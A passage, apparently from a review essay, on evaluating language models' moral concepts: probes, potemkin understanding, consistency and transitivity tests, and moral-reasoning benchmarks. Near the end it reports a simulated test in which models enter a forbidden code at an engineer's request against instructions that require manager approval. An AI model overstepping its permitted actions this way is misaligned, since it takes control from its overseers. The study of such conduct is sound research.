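Language models wrote much of the material in both studies, which may make the foundations look more distinct than they are. Yu and colleagues' instructions for new vignettes about emotional harm ruled out authority roles and conflicts between groups. This excluded cases such as a manager humiliating an employee, which involves both care and authority. Such restrictions are sensible for isolating a concept, but they remove many of the cases in which real moral concerns overlap.

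Yu and colleagues had experts review the new vignettes and asked 39 people, mostly doctoral students, to rate a sample. These participants rated the new vignettes about as wrong as the originals (3.31 against 3.45 on a five-point scale). The ratings don't show that people would assign the new vignettes to the same foundations.

Reblitz-Richardson used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write the sentence pairs from handwritten examples, and filtered them partly with a language model. A probe might therefore learn how language models typically write about loyalty. To check, Reblitz-Richardson built new directions for the 7B model from 30 of the psychologists' original vignettes. The new directions again shared a common part. But the two directions for the same foundation, one from each set of texts, had a similarity of 0.07 for authority and at most 0.21 for any foundation. This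 was lower than the average similarity of 0.41 between directions for different foundations built by the same method from the model-written sentences.

If these directions measured the foundations well, two measures of care should agree with each other more than either agrees with a measure of fairness. Five vignettes per foundation give a noisy direction, so the true agreement is probably higher. Even so, the choice of texts seems to matter a lot, as it did for Noël's probes for whether a model is being tested.

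The Reddit posts largely avoid the problem because people wrote and labelled them, but they also provide the weakest evidence, with AUROCs not far above chance.

### A theory of what people condemn

Even if better experiments found that a model's directions matched Moral Foundations Theory exactly, this would not show that the model had learned what is right or wrong, because the theory describes what people treat as moral matters, whether or not they are right to. Someone could accept that many people condemn disobedience to a parent and still think that an adult who marries against her father's wishes does nothing wrong. A model that represented her marriage as a violation of authority would have learned something true about how people think, but we would not yet know whether it had learned anything true about the morality of her choice.

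The directions also sort violations by kind, not by how wrong they are. A care direction could perfectly separate cruelty from bad manners without showing whether mocking a stranger is worse than slapping one, or whether a surgeon who causes pain has violated care at all.

The best reply is that steering connects the directions to moral judgement. Adding a foundation's direction makes models endorse that foundation more strongly, and the results on the second questionnaire suggest that the effect goes beyond a general tendency to agree. This is good evidence against the view that the directions are unused by-products of learning to predict text, but it doesn't show that their content is correct. If a model's concept of care covered only bodily injury, adding its care direction could still make it rate statements about compassion more highly, and the questionnaire score would not show that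 the model ignored humiliation.

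## Is consistency evidence that a concept is correct?

A model's answers can be checked against each other even for care, cruelty and fairness, which have no undisputed answer key, but two matching answers can both be wrong. Similarly, contrast-consistent search could satisfy its consistency rule by detecting the word "not". *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers the same question with "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German when the correct answer is Rabat. In the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5 translated or paraphrased questions and then answered both versions. Its answers often conflicted, even on simple facts, although it had produced the new version itself and so should have treated the two as equivalent.

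### Defining a concept and using it

Concepts with agreed definitions are the easiest place to test how much consistency reveals. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* examined whether models that can define a concept can also use it. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task:

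| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that includes the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is not directly comparable with the others. A model that guesses "yes" or "no" at random is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 equivalent to guessing. They did not double the other rates, because random guessing would almost never produce, for example, a correct haiku.

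In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers call this kind of failure a "potemkin", after the fake Potemkin villages, because the correct explanation gives a false appearance of understanding. They argue that no human would give that combination of answers.

Their argument explains why we normally trust a good definition. Let an interpretation *f* assign 1 to every valid use of a concept and 0 to every invalid one, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so the set of human interpretations, *F*ₕ, is small. A "keystone" *S* is a minimal set of questions such that

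if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Suppose everyone who misunderstands haikus thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven. Then asking how long the middle line is would be enough to show whether a person understands haikus. But a model might answer "seven" and still write middle lines of nine syllables, so the same question is a poor test of the model. An exam written for people is a reliable test of a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are ones that people also have.

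The argument assumes that a concept has a single correct interpretation. This is reasonable for a zero-sum game but not for fairness, where a keystone could show only that somebody understands one account of the concept, such as equal shares for everyone.

Some of the study's concepts raise this problem. Models had to decide whether Reddit posts showed a psychological bias such as catastrophizing, and the answer key was the majority view of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of these posts. It may have understood the biases less well, but some of the answers marked wrong could also be defensible readings of the posts.

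### Would people do better?

An online post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no human baseline. It also accuses the researchers of inflating their numbers by doubling them. The post wrongly halves all three rates, when only the classification rate was doubled, so Gemini 2.0's failure rate of 1.00 for generating game theory examples means it failed every time, not half the time. The missing baseline is a more serious problem, because the study's argument depends on a claim about which mistakes people make. The tasks also included extra constraints, such as using a different number in every cell of a payoff table, which a model could break while understanding the concept.

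More recent models still make mistakes about definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on deliberately falsified definitions. Every model missed the error in 69 of them. For example, one definition of "conversation" no longer specified that the conversation was between the user and the system. In 78 other cases, both models that reasoned before answering accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. Sometimes the reasoning model had filled in the missing part itself. Filling in the missing part is a failure to check the definition, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because a human expert might also supply a missing phrase without noticing.

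Whether a model applies a concept can also depend on how researchers ask. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) studied models that can state what somebody believes but fail to use that information to answer a further question. This gap varied with the model and the task, and extra help in the prompt and further training each narrowed it. A model that fails to apply a concept once may therefore still be able to apply it.

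### Consistently wrong

A model that misuses a concept might have a stable but mistaken version of it, or no stable version at all. To distinguish these possibilities, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate query, it asked each model whether each of its own answers was an example of the concept. The score is twice the share of disagreements, so 0 means that a model always agreed with itself and 1 means that it did no better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o and averaged 0.22, which means that the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time.

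DeepSeek-R1's consistency was a poor guide to how well it would use the concepts. It contradicted itself only 2% of the time, yet it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. It may have applied stable standards that were often wrong, or it may have picked easy examples when it could and done worse when it had to meet someone else's constraints.

In the study's other self-check, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its answers. It also graded answers into which it had deliberately introduced an error. On the same doubled scale, the average failure rate was 0.62, and o3-mini's was 0.66, even though it had almost never disagreed with its own examples. In one case, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but marked the answer wrong.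 The researchers treat the rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be mistaken. But a model could make such a mistake by miscounting the generations, even if it knows what a third cousin is.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) applied 12 tests of this kind to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, and then answers it. Consistency depended heavily on the test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own valid examples, but −0.08 when they judged correct answers for which they had written incomplete explanations. GPT-4o had the worst score for judging its own examples in the earlier study, but was nearly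 perfect on several similar tests in this one.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Across 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on medical exam questions. They estimate that going from chance to perfect consistency would roughly triple the odds of repeating a mistake (*p* = 0.036).

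The result doesn't show that consistency makes models worse. The pattern appeared when comparing models, but within a given model, the concepts used more consistently were not significantly more prone to mistakes (*p* = 0.66). The finding therefore rests mostly on differences among ten models, and it became much weaker without the test about incomplete explanations. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. Still, if consistency were a good substitute for checking against an answer key, the more consistent models should have repeated fewer mistakes.

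### Can a model rank moral wrongs?

Researchers don't need to define a moral concept to test whether a model applies it consistently. Suppose a model judges that throwing rocks at cows is worse than cheating in an exam, cheating is worse than interrupting the mayor's speech, and interrupting the speech is worse than throwing the rocks. These actions can't be ranked from most to least wrong in a way that fits all three judgements, because the judgements violate transitivity, which requires that if *x* is at least as wrong as *y*, and *y* is at least as wrong as *z*, then *x* is at least as wrong as *z*.

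Studies of models' preferences have found that such cycles become rarer as models improve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between states of the world and found cycles in under 1% of cases for the largest models. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles, although several models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the prompt.

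Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that a model whose choices fit no ranking cannot have weighed the wrongs against each other, and so lacks part of moral competence, however acceptable its individual answers are. They tested five models on one-sentence violations of seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, counting physical and emotional care separately. Seven violations make 21 pairs. For each pair, the model had to answer "1" or "2" to say which situation was morally worse, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They did this for six groups of violations, ranging from more to less severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models.

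Since these choices are probabilities, the researchers needed to decide what counts as following a ranking. They used three statistical models:

- The *weak utility model* requires a single ranking that the choices follow at least half the time for every pair.
- The *high certainty model* requires a single ranking that they follow at least 90% of the time for every pair.
- The *general random utility model* allows several rankings. For each choice, the model draws one of them at random and follows it.

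The table applies these definitions to four imaginary sets of choices among three wrongs.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The choices with probabilities 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C fail the random utility model. Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C, so if the first two choices are certain, the third must be too. The choices with probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 for the same pairs pass because mixing the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally produces them.

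Of the 60 real sets, 36 passed the weak utility model, 8 the high certainty model and 13 the random utility model. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10, 6 and 5 of its 12 sets passing the three models, in that order. Nine of DeepSeek V3.2's sets passed the weak utility model but none passed the high certainty model, so its choices usually fitted a ranking but did not follow it firmly.

These tests are strict because seven violations form 35 groups of three, and a cycle in any one group fails the whole set. If each group had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 30% of sets would fail, so the results do not necessarily conflict with *Utility Engineering*. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of choice fit a ranking, so a model that chose at random in each pair would pass the weak utility model about 0.24% of the time. Passing 36 of 60 sets is therefore strong evidence that the choices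 have some structure.

Presentation order had a more troubling effect. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the two situations in every pair, the ranking, or the list of violations of transitivity, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast first ranked a woman who swerves to run over a squirrel as the worst of seven wrongdoers. After the swap, it ranked her second least bad and reversed nearly all the rest of its ranking. Many of these answers may have depended on which situation was listed first. A model that always chose the first situation could pass all three tests if the pairs always listed the seven situations in the same order, and its ranking would reverse when the situations in each pair were swapped.

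Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off and read each answer from the model's probabilities for the first token, but models sometimes reach different conclusions when they can reason first. The researchers had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models because these probabilities aren't available for them. The order of presentation also affects people's moral judgements, and it isn't clear whether it affects models more. Psychologists have found that human moral judgements are transitive under suitable statistical models, but they have to estimate people's probabilities from repeated choices and allow for sampling error. Wasson and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly, so even a near-tie that leaned slightly the wrong way could make a set fail.

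### A ranking that appears only in the average

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak utility model and the random utility model. All four ranked physical care violations as the worst and loyalty violations as the least bad, much as most people do. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed the random utility model in every separate set. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

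An invented example with three wrongs shows how this can happen:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Reversed order | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | B beats A, A beats C, C beats B |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | A, then B, then C |

Neither set fits a ranking or a mixture of rankings, but their average fits both. Under the random utility model, if every set fits a mixture of rankings, their average always does too, and sets that don't fit one can still have an average that does. Under the weak utility model, the average can fit a ranking when the sets don't, but it can also fail to fit one when they all do.

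Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact. That seems right for Gemini, but averaging is not always misleading. If a model has a real ranking and also a slight preference for whichever situation comes first, averaging over both orders could remove the preference and reveal the ranking. Averaging over the six severity groups is harder to justify because the groups describe different acts. A coherent judge might produce a different ranking for each group, and the average could then match none of them. People had also rated the physical care violation as more serious than the loyalty violation in every group, so the shared ranking may partly reflect how bad the particular acts were rather than which principle they broke.

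### When inconsistency is reasonable

A group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's preferences are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) discusses the Condorcet paradox, in which three people each rank three options consistently, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to the paper, no reward model can represent such a cycle, because a reward model gives each response a single score during training. A language model learns from millions of writers with different values, so cycles in its preferences might come from a similar mixture of values.

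Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven models. Some of the questions were about which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete. The researchers modelled the probability of choosing *i* over *j* as

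*P*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *π*ₖ [*α*ₖ/2 + (1 − *α*ₖ) / (1 + exp(*θ*ⱼₖ − *θ*ᵢₖ))]

where *π*ₖ is how often ranking *k* applies, *θ*ᵢₖ is the score of person *i* in that ranking, and *α*ₖ is how often the model chooses at random. Allowing several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The same method divided human choices into a ranking that protected children and pregnant women (59%), one that protected people of high status such as doctors and executives (26%), and a minor one (15%).

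But several rankings also appeared when the models compared the populations of American cities, where only one ranking is correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 3rd out of 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues interpret the mixture as pluralism in the moral case and confusion in the factual one. That is plausible, but the statistics look the same in both cases, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred. The mixture of rankings about whom to save could therefore also reflect confusion.

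Wasson and colleagues found little support for mixtures, since only 13 of their 60 sets passed the test for the random utility model. But they required the probabilities in each set to fit a mixture almost exactly, while Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture with random noise predicted choices better than a single ranking did.

Reasonable uncertainty can also fail a strict test without any mixture of values. Suppose someone can't decide whether betraying a friend is worse than vandalising a grave. She is certain that vandalising two graves is worse than vandalising one, but she can't decide whether vandalising two is worse than the betrayal either. If she chose between the betrayal and each kind of vandalism exactly half the time, her choices would satisfy both the weak utility model and the random utility model. But if she called vandalising one grave worse than the betrayal 52%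 of the time, and vandalising two worse 48% of the time, she would fail all three tests because of a tiny fluctuation between choices she found almost equally difficult.

So the size and cause of an inconsistency both matter. A model that wavers over which of two serious wrongs is worse may be representing a hard question accurately. But if it confidently calls one worse, then confidently calls the other worse when their order is switched, it is responding to something that has no bearing on right and wrong, and that is much better evidence that it lacks a stable concept.

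### What a stable answer measures

Even perfectly consistent answers may not track the concept a model was asked about. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a Qwen3.5 model rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation expressed concern about safety, rights and explainability. The ratings agreed almost perfectly across five runs, with intraclass correlations above 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement. But the organisations that made the submissions had also answered a survey about these concerns, and the model's ratings barely correlated with their answers (0.029 for safety, 0.097 for explainability and 0.176 for rights).

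The ratings may still be useful. The prompt asked how prominent a concern was in a public document, while the survey asked how strongly the organisation felt it. Business associations, for instance, expressed more concern about AI risks in their submissions than in the survey. The ratings might measure public rhetoric well but not private opinion, and repeating them a hundred times wouldn't show whether this is so.

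The same doubt applies to a stable moral ranking. Transitivity rules out more than 99% of the possible sets of pairwise choices among seven wrongs, so it is a demanding test of whether a model has a ranking at all. But all 5,040 possible rankings pass this test, including those in which a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats does less wrong than an ambassador who jokes about the stupidity of Americans.

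## How is moral judgement scored when people disagree about the answers?

Almost everyone would reject a ranking that puts trapping stray cats below telling a rude joke. But people disagree about the answers to harder cases, so researchers have to decide what to compare a model's moral judgements with when scoring them. Some now score the model's reasons as well as its verdicts.

### Performance and competence

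Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. The group argues that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well once it is widely used.

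They describe three difficulties in testing for it. The first is that models have read the standard moral test questions and people's discussions of them, so they can imitate moral reasoning. The group therefore wants new, adversarial questions, written so that guessing the expected answer doesn't work. The second is that many considerations can bear on a single case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The third is that morality varies between cultures and between areas of life, which better questions can't fix. The group suggests that the world may need an international effort to write separate tests for different cultures.

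*Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb's slides for a Stanford course, gives a pair of cases that shows how such a test might work. A man is infertile, and his father offers to help him and his wife have a child. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. Either way, the husband will raise his own half-sibling, so a model that reacts only to the resemblance to incest would condemn both.

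These versions differ in several ways, so if a model condemns only the one with the secret affair, we can't tell whether the sex, the secrecy or the lack of consent led to that judgement. In a cleaner pair, the father would donate through the clinic both times, and the only difference would be whether the husband had agreed or had not been told. A competent model should judge the second version worse and give the husband's lack of consent as the reason. Moving the appointment from Monday to Tuesday should not change its judgement. A model might still be reacting to the mention of a secret, and the surprise party would help to detect that.

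### What 69 studies scored

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral competence. Most of them compared the model's verdicts with a supposed right answer:

| What the researchers did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the model for verdicts | 68 | 99% |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
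| Asked for justifications | 33 | 48% |
| Checked whether verdicts were consistent | 28 | 41% |
| Scored the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Scored whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 | 15% |
| Tested whether the model knew it needed more information | 3 | 4% |

None of the papers checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that had led to its verdict. Almost all of them tested models on cases that somebody had already reduced to the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

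One proposal is to score whether a model is reasonable, the standard that people in a diverse society apply to one another, instead of whether it gives a single right answer. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. The survey is not entirely clear about how new this is. It counts ten papers that scored whether verdicts were reasonable, but later calls the question of an acceptable range "still untouched".

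### Scoring reasons as well as verdicts

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral competence into five abilities: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and noticing what further information would help. They gave 12 short cases from earlier studies to six models and to 22 members of the public. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers, without being told which came from a model, and chose the better one on each ability.

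The researchers analysed these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source of answers a score *β*. The probability that a rater prefers source *i* to source *j* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ))

with the human answers fixed at *β* = 0. On these familiar cases, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five abilities, and four models did better at picking out the relevant features.

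In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases, removed morally loaded words, and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers. This time, three models did worse than the public at picking out the relevant features. The table converts the published scores for that ability into the chance that a rater would prefer the model's answer to the human one.

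| Model | Familiar cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The reversal is real but modest, and its cause is unclear because the cases were new as well as noisy, and the models may have been trained on the familiar ones. The human baseline was also stricter than a typical person's answers, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each case. A model that scored below it might still have beaten a typical person.

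The raters agreed only moderately. On average, about 73% of those who judged the same pair of answers chose the more popular one. If eight people chose at random, on average about 64% of them would still choose the more popular answer.

### When the irrelevant detail is added on purpose

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) avoid human raters in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Their test, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4 that cover different combinations of moral foundations in settings from family life to public institutions. A model lists the morally relevant features of each case, then lists them again after the researchers add something irrelevant: extra details, a short emotional story, or an unrelated chat history. Two experts checked 30 of the cases with extra details and agreed almost completely that the additions didn't matter morally.

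To compare two lists, the researchers turn each feature into an embedding, find the most similar feature on the other list, and average these similarities. They also calculate a floor for each model, the similarity between its lists for unrelated cases, and these floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. With irrelevant material added, all eight models had average scores between 0.80 and 0.86, each at least about 0.16 above the model's floor. A much smaller model, included to check that the measure could detect failure, scored at or below the average floor in several conditions.

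Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always listed the same generic concerns would look perfectly stable. The floor partly addresses this, because such a model's lists for unrelated cases would be just as similar. A bigger weakness is that an average can hide one bad entry. If a model lists ten features, and nine match its original list at 0.86 while the tenth, an irrelevant distraction, matches at only 0.60, the average is still 0.83. The added material did change how many features most models listed, and the researchers can't rule out that some of those changes were moral ones.

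This more favourable result is consistent with the earlier experiment because the tests differed. The models were newer and had been set to reason at length. They were also compared with their own answers instead of with good human ones, so a model could be stable and still overlook something a person would notice. The cases were easier too, because for MORPH-1K the researchers favoured those whose vocabulary most clearly signalled the intended moral concern, whereas in 2025 they had removed morally loaded words.

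### Giving models the philosophers' task

*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's analysis of a dilemma against a rubric, a list of points that a philosopher thinks a good analysis should cover. Another language model decides whether the analysis covers each point. Leading models scored about 60% to 75%, which looked like evidence that they reason poorly about morality.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers were trying to list everything that mattered, while the models were writing essays, and a good essay leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered.

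| Model | Coverage by its rubric | Score for its open-ended analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have most of the moral knowledge the philosophers were looking for. But the test may be too easy, since Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on it. A longer list of criteria is more likely to include something close to each of the philosopher's points, and it doesn't show whether the model could tell which points matter most.

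On 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria that appeared only in the rubrics of 11 models and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' rubrics. Nearly half of the models' additional criteria concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers wouldn't call all of these moral considerations. The counts for harms and benefits were similar, with 878 criteria found only in the models' rubrics and 917 only in the philosophers'.

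Zhu and Lazar then examined MoReBench's rubrics. The philosophers who wrote them had been told to use criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged many criteria as breaking this rule and proposed broader versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The two models changed 44% of the criteria. When the same answers were rescored with the revised criteria, the average for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

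Broader criteria are easier to meet, so the rise in scores doesn't show that the narrower ones were unfair. Some clearly were, since they combined several demands or required particular wording. But a very specific criterion can also capture something that a careful philosopher noticed about the dilemma and a generic answer would miss. After the rewriting, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6, so the revised test is worse at telling models apart. Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody has asked people to write the open-ended analyses, so we don't know whether the original 60% was above or below the human level.

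The move from pessimism to optimism across these four papers by Kilov, Snoswell, Zhu and their colleagues came with newer models and different ways of measuring. Lazar co-wrote all four, so the change is not a disagreement between rival research groups.

### Whose judgement sets the standard?

Snoswell and colleagues object to treating the public's majority view as correct, partly because majorities can be inconsistent, as in the Condorcet paradox. A majority's verdict can also be inconsistent with its reasons. Suppose three people agree that a man did wrong if, and only if, he made a promise and it was binding before he broke it.

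| | Did he promise? | Would the promise be binding? | Did he do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but a model that matched the majority on every question would give answers that contradict the principle they all share. Defenders of the majority can reply that people are generally good at judging clear cases, which is why Kilov and colleagues still call human judgement the best available proxy. In this example, the inconsistency can't arise if the answer key includes only answers that more than two-thirds of people accept. But the key then leaves out the questions on which people are most divided.

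Researchers could instead score models against the answers of trained ethicists. Kilov and colleagues note that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would repeat their mistakes, and the same could be true of ethics. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* suggests comparing models with people trained in ethics, as a harder test than comparison with the public. Yet in the 2025 experiment, raters did not prefer the philosophers' answers to the public's on any of the five abilities.

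That isn't decisive, because the raters were also members of the public and may not have rewarded subtle points they had missed themselves. The comparison also used just nine philosophers and 12 cases. But anyone who discounts the raters needs some other evidence that ethicists judge better, of the kind a proof can provide in mathematics. Ethicists also disagree with one another, so anyone who uses them as the standard must still decide which ones to use.

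Snoswell and colleagues propose an acceptable range of answers, which would allow for such disagreement. A student quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's slides asks who defines the range and what happens when people disagree about that. Crowds at London bear-baitings, for example, would have considered the entertainment clearly acceptable. The best reply is that people who can't agree on the right answer can often agree that certain answers are unacceptable, and a test can use those without defining the range exactly. Snoswell and colleagues also require adequate reasons and consistency, which makes it harder to pass by copying local opinion, but somebody still has to decide which reasons are adequate.

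### Conditions that need no human baseline

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to avoid choosing a human standard at all. They argue that whatever values we want a model to follow, its decisions must first form a coherent policy. They test for this with four conditions, where *p* is how often the model takes a particular action:

| Condition | What it requires | Score before corrections for chance |
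|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability (*S*) | Rewording the case makes no difference | 1 if all wordings give the same *p*; 0 if they split as evenly as possible between always and never |
| Monotonicity (*M*) | As the stakes rise, *p* moves in one direction or stays the same | Net change in *p* ÷ total movement in *p* |
| Decisiveness (*D*) | The model does much the same thing each time | 1 − 4 × the average of *p*(1 − *p*) |
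| Pareto viability (*P*) | The model picks an option that everyone affected prefers and the authorities permit | 2 × the share of correct choices − 1 |

For example, if *p* goes from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and then back up to 0.3 as the stakes rise, the net change is 0.6 and the total movement is 1.0, so *M* is 0.6. A model that acts half the time at every level has a *D* of 0. The overall score is (*S* × *M* × *D* × *P*)^(1/4), with any negative *P* counted as 0, so a 0 on any one of the four makes the overall score 0.

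Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors a chemical plant and finds a leak. A site engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the spill, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, it must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one. In the third, it works for a financial company. A prospective customer asks what happens to personal data, but the model has been told to link to the privacy policy instead of answering directly. Each dilemma had five wordings and five levels of seriousness, and the researchers ran each combination 100 times. They measured *P* using additional versions that had a clear answer.

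The models' average scores across the three jobs ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. For eight of the nine models, changing only the wording shifted how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's largest shift was 99 points. Success in one job was a weak predictor of success in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data question.

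These results look much worse than those from MORPH-1K, but MORPH-1K tests which features a model thinks matter, while this test requires a decision. A model could list the same considerations every time and still weigh them differently when the wording changes. Some independent evidence supports this. The emotional stories in MORPH-1K came from an earlier study, and Zhu and Lazar report that the stories could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30% in that study. In MORPH-1K, the same stories left the lists of features largely unchanged.

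A coherent policy can be terrible, just as a stable ranking can. Libert and colleagues reply that they are proposing a minimum requirement for alignment, not a target, and that they designed the test to accept opposing principles. On the data question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details and Kimi K2.6 usually withheld them, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. The requirement still excludes a model that decides at random, whatever values one would like it to have.

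The conditions still require some moral judgement, because somebody has to decide which changes to a case are irrelevant, as with Klein's edits to online comments. People will agree about this more readily than about the verdicts, at least for changes of punctuation or the day of the week. They may not agree about the opposite failure, when a model ignores a change that should matter. In the chemical leak case, several smaller models did what the engineer asked whether the spill was contained or threatened a school. They received some of the highest scores in the study because monotonicity allows a model's behaviour to stay the same as the stakes rise.

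## Could a model agree with people on every case and still have the wrong moral concept?

Nearly every test of a model's moral concepts relies on people's judgement at some point. If people can all be wrong about a concept at once, a model could agree with them on every case and still have it wrong. This can certainly happen with physical concepts, but philosophers disagree about whether it can happen with moral ones. Much of the debate is about two thought experiments involving distant planets.

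### "Water" on Twin Earth

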